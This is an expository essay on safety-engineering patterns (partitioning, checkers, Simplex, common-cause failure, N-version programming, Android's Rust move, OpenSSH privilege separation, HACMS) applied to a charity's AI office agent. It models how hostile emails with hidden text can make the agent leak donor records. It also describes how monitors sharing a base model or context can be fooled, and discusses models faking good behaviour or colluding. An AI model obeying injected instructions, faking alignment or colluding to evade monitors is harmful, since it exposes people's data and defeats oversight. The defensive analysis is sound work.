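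Refusing to act is not safe in every system. An aircraft's flight controls, for example, have to keep working. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) describes the requirement that the Space Shuttle's computers continue the mission after any one failure and land safely after any two. The office agent is an easier case because a late receipt does little harm.

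### Sharing one computer

Giving every function its own computer is expensive, so modern aircraft often run several functions on one machine. Engineers then use partitioning to keep the functions separate.

For memory, Saltzer and Schroeder describe a hardware register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound. Whenever a program refers to a memory address *x*, the hardware checks that

base ≤ *x* < base + bound

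and blocks the access if it is outside that range. Only one trusted program, the supervisor, can change the two numbers. A faulty program can still corrupt its own memory but not its neighbour's.

A fixed schedule can give each program its own slot of processor time. A program caught in an endless loop uses up only its own slot, and the next program still runs on time. The drawback is idle capacity, because a busy program cannot borrow an unused slot.

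Partitioned programs still share some hardware, and every shared mechanism is a possible path between them. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommended sharing as few mechanisms as possible. The testing company Rapita Systems quotes a warning in ARINC 653, an avionics standard for software on partitioned computers, that compliance does not assure robust partitioning, so engineers have to demonstrate the robustness separately.

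### A simple checker over a complex component

Some components are too complex to verify, but their output is easy to check. In the doer/checker pattern, a complex doer produces results and a simple checker blocks any that break a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend this arrangement when constructing a result is harder than checking it. They say a thoroughly verified checker can increase both a system's safety and people's confidence in it. The checker may need little information about the doer. Protection systems in nuclear plants, for example, rely on a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity instead of a detailed model of the core.

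The charity's policy gate is a checker of this kind. Writing a polite answer to a donor requires a language model, but comparing the recipient's address with the one on file takes a few lines of code. The gate will still pass a rude or false message to the right donor. A checker also adds running time and some false alarms, and designers must decide what happens after it blocks something.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, has an answer to that last problem for machines such as aircraft and robots. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers understand well. The engineers work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes the machine's state, such as its position and speed, this set is often

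*x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1,

where *P* is a table of numbers chosen so that the simple controller always makes *x*ᵀ*Px* smaller. Geometrically, the set is an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. The complex controller normally runs the machine. When its next command could take the state outside the ellipse, a switch hands control to the simple controller while recovery is still possible.

The safety argument relies on the switch, the simple controller, the sensors and the equations for how the machine moves, but not on the complex controller. The machine may perform less well, because the switch sometimes intervenes when the complex controller would have kept the machine safe. There are no such equations for office correspondence. The nearest equivalent at the charity would be a fixed acknowledgement that the system sends whenever the gate blocks a reply, with a copy of the email to a member of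 staff.

### Which faults does each pattern cover?

Whether a checker helps depends partly on where it runs. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026), in *SafeDSE*, present a tool that chooses a safety pattern for each function of an embedded system, along with the processor core that will run each part and the schedule. The tool works with two classes of fault. Random hardware faults are physical, such as a damaged core. Systematic faults are built in, such as an error that comes with one type of core and the software tools for it. These are some of the patterns in its catalogue:

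| Pattern | Where the parts run | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|
| Doer and checker | Same core | Systematic |
| Doer and checker | Different cores | Random hardware |
| Doer and checker, diverse | Different types of core | Both |
| Two full copies that must agree | Separate containment regions, different types of core | Both |
| Two pairs of copies, one on standby | Separate containment regions | Random hardware |

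A checker on the doer's own core can catch some software errors because it uses a different algorithm, but damage to the core may corrupt both the doer's answer and the checker's verdict. The last row shows that more copies do not necessarily cover more kinds of fault. Four copies on the same type of core can share a systematic fault, whereas a doer and one checker on different types of core have some protection against both classes of fault. However, the four copies allow the function to continue after one pair fails. The coverage entries are assumptions based on earlier catalogues, not measurements by Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki.

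The tool was tested on nine design problems with timing limits. Rules that fixed the patterns before placing the parts on cores sometimes found no workable design or, under the main pricing assumptions, a more expensive one. Choosing everything together always found a workable design at the lowest cost. This supports deciding on patterns and placement together, though the prices were illustrative.

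Boundaries can also save money. IEC 61508 assigns protective functions to four safety integrity levels, with stricter development methods at each level. The highest level required by any software on a processor core applies to all software on that core, unless developers can show independence. Experts cited by Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki estimated that moving from level 2 to level 3 may double development costs, so certified partitioning can pay for itself.

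SafeDSE does not consider attackers. If the charity's agent can run code on the same computer as the gate, an attacker who takes over the model may be able to alter the gate. This would break Anderson's rule against tampering, so the gate should run on a machine or in a partition that the agent cannot change.

### The office agent as a graph

Boundaries also let engineers reason about failures too rare to test for. Kopetz (2004) considers a system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours but is built from components that fail once in a million hours. Engineers measure how often each containment region fails and combine these rates in a model of how the regions are connected.

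A small version of this works for the office agent. Draw a point for each component, and an arrow wherever a failure in one can cause a failure in the next. Each arrow carries the probability that the failure crosses it, given that it has got that far. With invented numbers, the arrows are:

- inbox to model, *a* = 0.02: the model obeys a malicious email;
- model to database, *b* = 0.5: the model then obtains records it should not have;
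- database to message tool, *c* = 0.8: the records leave in a message to the attacker.

The records physically return through the model on their way out, but the arrows follow the order in which things go wrong. A leak requires all three crossings, so its probability is

*abc* = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.008,

or 800 leaks per 100,000 malicious emails.

Suppose the charity now adds a web browser, and the records can leave through it with probability *d* = 0.5. The two paths share their first two arrows and then divide. If the two exits fail independently, at least one of them lets the records out with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*) = 0.9. The probability of a leak becomes

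*ab*[1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)] = 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.009.

Fixing a known vulnerability changes one of these numbers, the chance *a* that the model obeys a malicious email. This 2% chance is the combined effect of many weaknesses. Suppose that hidden text works 1.2% of the time, and let *r* be the chance that at least one other weakness works. If these are independent, 1 − (1 − 0.012)(1 − *r*) = 0.02, which gives *r* ≈ 0.0081. Fixing the hidden-text weakness then lowers *a* from 0.02 to 0.0081. A real team would not know *r*, because it includes weaknesses that nobody has found.

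The table compares this repair with changes to the design. The policy gate checks only message recipients and lowers *c* from 0.8 to 0.01. The last column sets *a* to 1 to represent an attacker who has found wording that works every time.

| Design | Leaks per 100,000 malicious emails | Chance of a leak once the attacker controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| Message tool only | 800 | 40% |
| Message tool and browser | 900 | 45% |
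| The same, with hidden text fixed | 364 | 45% |
| Message tool and browser, with gate on messages | 505 | 25% |
| Message tool with gate, no browser | 10 | 0.5% |
| No access from model to database | 0 | 0% |

Fixing the hidden-text problem prevents more than half of the leaks in the first column, which is more than the gate prevents while the browser remains. The fix prevents none in the last column, because that attacker doesn't use hidden text. The gate cuts leaks through its own path by a factor of 80, but the records can still leave through the browser. When the charity removes the browser as well, leaks fall from 505 to 10.

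Removing access to the database sets *b* to 0. Every path to a leak includes that arrow, so the product is zero whatever the values of *a*, *c* and *d*, and nobody has to know how many weaknesses the model has or what they are. Narrowing limits the probability of a leak without making it zero. If every path crosses one arrow and the probability there is at most 0.01, the probability of a leak is also at most 0.01, even if an attacker always controls the model. If there are several exits, the bound is the sum of their probabilities.

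The zero applies only to the graph as drawn, and the real system may have connections that the team forgot to include. The calculation also assumes that the two exits fail independently, but one cause may open both. The 0.01 for the gate is best read as the team's estimate of the chance that its rules contain a usable gap. Because the rules are fixed, an attacker who finds such a gap can use it every time.

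### Can a safeguard cause an accident?

Perrow objected that each added safeguard makes a system more complex, and his objection applies to some boundaries. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some of the fuel melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. The metal came from plates the designers had added late in the project to make the reactor safer. In a more ordinary example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who install a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay must then consider the hazards of that system failing.

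The history of flight computers supports Perrow to some extent. Lala and Harper write that in the early days it was "all too easy" to build a system with duplicate parts that failed more often than a single computer. Designers had often overlooked how faults would spread between the copies and how the copies would reach agreement. Each Apollo spacecraft that went to the moon relied on one guidance computer, which used a single type of simple circuit for all its logic. Computers of this design ran for more than 100,000 hours in total without a recorded permanent failure.

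Perrow's objection applies to adding components but not to removing connections. A system with *n* components can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections, and one more component can add another 2*n*. The office agent with its browser has five components, counting the inbox, so it can have up to 20 connections. A sixth component could bring the number to 30. Removing a connection lowers the count and adds no new part that could fail. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that resilience mechanisms should break tight coupling and interactive complexity instead of adding to them.

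The objection does apply to the policy gate, which is a new part with its own bugs. The gate is still a reasonable addition because it has few connections and would most likely fail by refusing legitimate messages. A large checker that used a second language model to read every email would be harder to defend on these grounds.

Removing a connection can lead people to create a new one outside the software, where the drawing doesn't show it. If the agent cannot compile a mailing list, an employee in a hurry may export all the donor records to a spreadsheet and email it to a printing company. Saltzer and Schroeder's last principle, psychological acceptability, addresses this problem by requiring protection to be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. The charity would therefore need to provide a safe way to produce mailing lists before it blocked the unsafe one.

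## When do several safeguards fail together?

Suppose the charity places three safeguards between a hostile email and the donor records. A filter screens incoming mail, a second language model reviews each reply the agent drafts, and a volunteer reads the replies before they go out. Each safeguard misses 1 attack in 100. It is tempting to multiply the three rates and conclude that 1 attack in a million gets past all of them. But the full rule for the probability that all three miss is

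P(filter misses) × P(model misses, given that the filter missed) × P(volunteer misses, given that both missed).

The second and third terms are 1 in 100 only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance that another misses. They probably aren't independent here, since the same employee may have set up the filter, written the reviewing model's instructions and trained the volunteer, all from one list of known attacks. An email unlike anything on the list would then have a good chance of passing all three.

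### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to put a number on common-cause failure is the beta-factor model. It divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction *β* comes from a shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and the rest are independent. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *q*, then to a close approximation

P(all fail) = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]^*n*.

The charity has three safeguards (*n* = 3), and each misses 1 attack in 100 (*q* = 0.01). If a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from the shared cause, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.00000073, so about 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. That is a thousand times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 found by simply multiplying the three miss rates.

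Adding more safeguards hardly helps. Two safeguards let through 1 attack in 925, three let through about 1 in 1,000, and thirty would do no better than three, because the term *βq* does not depend on *n*. If the charity instead reduced *β* from 10% to 2%, for example by having someone else train the volunteer from different material, about 1 attack in 5,000 would get through.

The nuclear industry led the development of these methods. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline to a US reactor safety study of 1975. The beta-factor model is crude. PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* explains that the model assumes the shared cause disables every component in the group, so it cannot represent a cause that disables only two safeguards out of three.

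Engineers usually get *β* from a checklist, such as the one in an annex to IEC 61508, which awards points for design features that keep components apart. More points give a lower *β*. *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model* in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* has a similar list with two columns of scores. In the first column, two programmable channels earn up to 85 points if they are on separate circuit boards and 95 if in separate rooms or buildings. Pairing an electronic channel with a mechanical one earns up to 100, but pairing a computer with hardwired electronics earns 70.

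These scores are expert judgements, and field data can contradict them. According to *Typical Common Cause?*, an engineering blog post, many practitioners simply enter 2%, but a 2015 report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF derived some surprisingly high values from equipment in use. An engineer scoring two language models would also need to ask different questions, such as whether they share a base model, because running them in separate rooms would make little difference.

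### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Running copies of an ordinary program in separate rooms does not protect against software bugs, because every copy has the same bugs. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without communicating and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The argument that this would make systems very reliable depended on the teams' programs failing independently.

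*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a direct test of that assumption. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from a reference program's.

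Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles rather than the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused either mistake. Each shared fault they analysed occurred in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain these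 faults.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that majority votes among three of these programs were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single programs. However, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

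### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown mathematically how teams that never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let *θ*(*x*) be the proportion of all the programmers who might take on a task whose programs would fail on input *x*. This measures how hard the input is. Two teams chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs *X* that occur in use gives

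P(both fail) = E[*θ*(*X*)²] = (E[*θ*(*X*)])² + Var[*θ*(*X*)].

The first term on the right is the answer from simple multiplication. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input that occurs is equally hard and positive otherwise. In any realistic task some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Suppose two companies independently write filters for hostile email. Nine emails in ten are easy, and both filters catch them all. The remaining tenth are hard, and each filter misses 10% of those. Each filter therefore misses 1 email in 100 overall, and both miss 10% × 10% of the hard tenth, or 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1 in 10,000. The true rate is higher because a miss by the first filter is a sign that the email is hard, which raises the chance that the second also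 misses it from 1% to 10%.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, *θ*_A or *θ*_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A(*X*)] × E[*θ*_B(*X*)] + Cov[*θ*_A(*X*), *θ*_B(*X*)].

The covariance between two safeguards' failures can be negative, which means they fail together less often than independent safeguards would. For example, if one filter misses only some emails with hidden text, the other misses only some that impersonate an auditor, and no email does both, then no malicious email gets past both filters. However, Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and they advise measuring the dependence. They also warn that writing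 the second program with a different method may reduce shared failures, but that method may be so much less reliable that using the better method for both programs would be safer.

Showing by testing that a set of safeguards meets a given failure rate takes as many failure-free tests as showing it for a single safeguard. Multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates requires less testing, but it assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

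All these formulas average over the inputs that occur in ordinary use, so they do not cover inputs an attacker chooses. Two filters' failures can have a negative covariance over a year's mail, yet both filters can still let the same carefully chosen email through.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. They had 23 models, run through five agent products, each write a program in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 initial tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

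Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The task was to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using a different agent product gave little protection. Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different products and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same product.

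Majority voting among three programs lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. But the benefit was uneven. One very bad program caused more than half of all the single programs' failures, and any two good programs could outvote it. About 68% of the groups of three never failed. The other 32% failed on an average of 416 inputs, about the same as the average for the other faulty programs running alone (406). Voting therefore corrected isolated mistakes almost completely but gave almost no protection against the shared mistake, much as the beta-factor model would predict.

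Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data and related models among the possible causes of shared failures, but their experiment cannot separate these from the difficulty of the task. Human programmers also made geometry errors in 1986, so the task itself probably causes at least some of the shared failures.

### Alignment techniques that share weaknesses

AI developers often describe their safety work as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the layers are independent. They compared seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system's own behaviour safe:

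- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
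- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

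Dung and Mai then judged which of seven conditions could cause each technique to fail. "Yes" in the table means the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or lost performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
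| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
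| Lessons from alignment training carry over dangerously to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical columns, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three techniques are also cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. A developer who used all three would still have little protection against, say, a model that had learned early to fake good behaviour. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries high risk.

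They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only condition marked "Yes" for both is dangerous generalisation to new situations. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses, but they expect it to be less capable than ordinary models, which gives companies a reason not to build it. They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails differently from others, even if it fails more often. In the beta-factor model, this means accepting a higher *q* in exchange for a lower *β*.

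The table's entries are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. A shared "Yes" does not mean that two techniques will always fail together, and the table gives no probabilities from which to calculate *β*. Some entries are also disputable. For example, the table marks amplification as not vulnerable to faked good behaviour or collusion, but the paper's text says it may be prone to both. The overlap among the three cheap techniques is more convincing because it follows from how similar they are.

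Dung and Mai left monitoring and other controls on an imperfect model out of the comparison. They consider these controls promising additions because such methods work so differently from alignment training.

### Monitors that share a model, its training or its context

A monitor works differently from the model it watches only if its builders keep the two separate. If the charity's reviewing model and its agent share a base model, wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Sharing a base model is cheaper and more convenient. Dung and Mai note that training with AI feedback has worked even when the model giving the ratings and the model receiving them started out the same. This makes the method practical for training, but a monitor built this way would inherit the base model's blind spots.

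A reviewing model from another company would remove some of those blind spots. But the two companies probably trained their models on much of the same public text, and the coding agents' shared mistakes suggest that switching suppliers may help less than it appears to.

Context is easier to separate. If the reviewing model reads the incoming email to understand the agent's reply, it also reads any instructions an attacker has hidden there. The charity could show it only the reply and the recipient's address, so that an attacker would have to make the agent copy the hidden instructions into the reply to reach the reviewer. But the reviewer then could not check whether the reply answers the donor's question. The policy gate avoids all three problems because it has no training and does not read the email, but it can share other things with the agent, such as a computer or a wrong address in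 the database.

### Can a safety layer use information from the AI it guards?

Hiding everything from a safeguard makes it cautious. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, worked out what a safety layer in a self-driving car can safely take from the AI that drives it. They started from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which applies the Simplex pattern to detecting obstacles. A machine-learning system drives the car, while a simple program looks for obstacles in measurements from a laser scanner. The program provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

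*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program. Engineers can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the driving system misses an obstacle, the program brakes. However, it does not know where the lanes are, so it may also brake for a car parked in the next lane.

The new design gives the safety program the lane boundaries that the driving system has detected. To decide whether this is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of how faults spread, like the one for the office agent. The safety program may use information from a function only if no chain of arrows connects that function with the obstacle detector in either direction. Let *D* = 1 mean that the driving system's obstacle detector is faulty, *L* = 0 that its lane detector is correct, and *A* = 1 that the car takes a wrong action. Their theorem is

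P(*A* = 1 | *L* = 0, *D* = 1) = 0.

A missed obstacle can cause a wrong action only if the safety program fails too. The lane detector is the only new source of faults in the safety program, and the theorem assumes the detector is correct, so the original guarantee against missed obstacles still holds.

If the obstacle detector and the safety program that backs it up both used information from the same function, such as a program that cleans up the sensor data, one fault in that function could make both fail. Bansal and colleagues therefore prohibit the safety program from using information from such a function.

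Using the lane detector makes the safety program less effective when the lane and obstacle detectors fail together. As an invented example, suppose a fault in either detector has a 50% chance of causing a wrong action, and a lane detector fault has a 20% chance of misleading the safety program. When both detectors are faulty, the chance of a wrong action is 75% with no safety program, 50% with Perception Simplex and 55% with the new design.

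In simulation, the researchers made the driving system miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it in all ten runs, while the two guarded designs, Perception Simplex and the new design, never did. When it was in the next lane, no car hit it, but the car with Perception Simplex finished its route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for the new design. These runs illustrate the gain in performance, but the safety claim depends on the proof, which assumes, among other things, that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car.

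The assumption about lanes deserves the most scrutiny. Bansal and colleagues call the two detectors independent because neither uses the other's output. This is a weaker condition than statistical independence. Both detectors use the same sensors, and in the simulation both were parts of one driving model. An unfamiliar road or a gap in the training data might confuse both at once, and then *L* = 0 would be false just when the guarantee was needed. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that misjudges its lane is already dangerous, so its designers have to make lane detection work anyway, as they do the brakes. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but someone still has to estimate how often both detectors fail at once.

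The charity could apply the same rule to its policy gate. A mail server can check the digital signature on a staff member's email without involving the model, so the gate could use the result to decide whether to allow a reply to a new address. The gate could not safely use the model's summary of who sent the email, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary.

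## What happened in ordinary software when design replaced patching?

Engineers have sometimes changed the design of software that they had protected mainly by patching, or barely protected at all. Three such changes have been described in detail: Google's adoption of safer programming languages for Android, the division of the remote-login program OpenSSH into two parts, and a US military project that rebuilt the software of a drone and a helicopter.

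### Android and memory errors

A program written in C or C++ can read or write memory that belongs to another part of the program, or keep using memory it has already released. Attackers can often use these errors to take control of the whole program. Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent nearly all of them. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause such an error, and automatic checks stop a program that tries to read past the end of a list. In effect, the language puts a coupling boundary around each piece of data, so a bug in one function can no longer corrupt the memory of another.

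Google had searched hard for these errors. Google (2024) reports that OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped people find and fix more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. But researchers kept finding flaws in code that had already been fuzzed extensively. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages.

Google (2024) says that memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. The share fell below 20% in 2025. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) shows that the number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024. The falling share was therefore not simply the result of other flaws becoming more common.

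Together, these figures imply that vulnerabilities of all other kinds rose from about 70 to about 114 a year, which is roughly what one would expect if the code doubles every six years, as Google assumes in a simulation. The new languages removed most memory errors but had no obvious effect on other flaws. Removing memory errors was still important, because they tend to be more severe than other flaws and attackers are more likely to exploit them.

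Android still needs patches. Arghire (2026), in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of the flaws let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. The more than 200 vulnerabilities patched that month exceed the roughly 150 implied for all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same components.

### Why did the old code become safer?

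Google did not rewrite Android, and most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The old code improved because people kept finding and fixing its flaws while developers added few new ones. If vulnerabilities last λ years on average and their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, the fraction that remains after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ).

Google's simulation uses an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. After five years, e^(−2) of the vulnerabilities remain, or about 13.5%, so new code has 7.4 times as many per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes researchers measured in a range of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

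In a growing C++ program, new code adds flaws while patching removes them, so the total may never fall. Once most new code is in Rust, it adds far fewer memory errors, and patching can reduce the total. Android's improvement depended on both Rust and patching. The improvement is also consistent with the slow decline that Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD's oldest flaws.

Google was also strengthening its existing C and C++ code during the same years, and says this may be why memory errors fell faster than in the simulation. The published figures do not separate the two effects.

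### How much safer is the new code?

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding one is consistent with an expected count of up to about 4.7, or just under one per million lines. That would still be a thousandfold improvement over C and C++. People have also had less time to search the Rust code. If they had found only a tenth of its flaws, the density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than in C and C++.

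The tasks may have differed too. To compare how smoothly the work went, Vander Stoep looked at changes of similar size from overlapping groups of Google developers, which controls for some differences. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review, and developers had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. The comparison of flaw densities has no such controls, and nobody assigned tasks to the two languages at random. Easier tasks could explain part of the gap in flaw density, but the gap is a factor of several hundred, and task difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it.

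The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, in code marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers do some things that the compiler cannot check. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. The flaw could make the program write past the end of a block of memory, but Android's memory manager surrounds large blocks with areas that no program may touch. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silent corruption, and developers fixed the flaw before any public release.

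### Splitting OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Its server program needs superuser privilege, or complete control of the machine, to check passwords and start sessions. Originally, the code that read data from the network had this privilege too, so a bug there could let a stranger take control of the computer.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman divided the server into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged child process. The child handles all network traffic. Until the user logs in, it has no special rights and sees only an empty directory it cannot write to. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request before carrying it out.

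The monitor accepts a short list of requests in a fixed order. The child can first request help setting up encryption, then a check of the user's name, and then a check of the password. An invalid request makes the monitor shut down. The child never receives the server's secret signing key. Instead, it sends the monitor the data to be signed and gets the signature back. After a successful login, the monitor starts a new child with only the user's rights.

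Provos and colleagues then examined five flaws that had given attackers superuser privilege in earlier versions:

| Location of the flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker would get after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Code that processes network packets | Anyone | An unprivileged process |
| zlib, an outside compression library | Anyone | An unprivileged process |
| Challenge-response login | Anyone | An unprivileged process |
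| Code that manages channels within a connection | A logged-in user | The user's existing rights |
| Code that passes on Kerberos login tickets | A logged-in user | The user's existing rights |

The split would have contained all five flaws, including some that nobody knew about when the team built it. It contained even the zlib flaw, which an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found. However, an attacker in control of the child process could still use up the machine's resources or open connections to other computers on the local network.

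After the split, about two-thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without special privilege. If errors are spread evenly, the split should contain about two-thirds of them. Five randomly chosen flaws would then all fall in the unprivileged code about 13% of the time, so the fact that all five were contained is only weak evidence that the split contains more than two-thirds of errors.

### A drone and a helicopter

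The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a stricter test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It first had a professional red team try to break into a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The attackers had six weeks and full access to the source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that they took over the quadcopter in flight after crashing its operator's computer. DARPA's case study, *HACMS*, reports that Boeing's engineers were confident the helicopter was immune. The red team compromised it within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*).

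The researchers rebuilt both aircraft around seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls memory and communication between other programs. Experts had spent years producing a computer-checked mathematical proof that seL4 meets its specification and keeps programs apart.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* how engineers can fit such a kernel to an existing aircraft. They first run all the old software for planning missions and communicating with the ground inside one virtual machine on top of seL4. This step adds no security by itself, because every part can still reach every other part. The engineers then divide the software among several partitions with narrow connections between them. Finally, they replace the most critical parts with small new programs in a safer language. On the helicopter,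 Boeing's engineers did most of this work themselves. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have vulnerabilities.

For the main test, the red team received administrator rights in the Linux partition, so they could run any code there. This is like setting *a*, the chance that a malicious email takes over the model, to 1 in the office agent's graph. On the quadcopter, they destroyed the camera application in mid-flight. After six weeks, they had not escaped from the partition or disturbed either aircraft's flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with pilots aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB device attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely.

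The attackers could still send false data from the camera partition through its permitted connection, so the software that received the data had to check it. The programme also did not cover several kinds of attack, including radio jamming and hardware tampering. An attacker with an authorised operator's credentials could still have ordered the aircraft to crash.

The tests before and after the rebuild don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the original quadcopter accepted unencrypted commands and adding encryption would have stopped some attacks under either design. The test from inside the partition is better evidence for separation because the attackers did not have to break in first. All these accounts come from people who funded, managed or worked on the programme. The red team's failure over six weeks also has the same limits as any other clean test record, though it is more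 persuasive here because there was also a proof that the partition would hold.

### When an assumption fails

Every boundary in these systems relies on hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in the way modern processors save time. When a processor is waiting for a value from memory, it predicts what the program will do next and starts that work early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. The discarded work can still leave traces in the processor's fast memory, and another program can detect them by measuring how long later operations take. These traces can reveal secrets, which software designers had assumed was impossible.

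Spectre let data leak between programs even when the software separating them had no bugs. It was a very large common-cause failure, because it affected processors from several manufacturers and undermined process separation, containers and other kinds of isolation at the same time.

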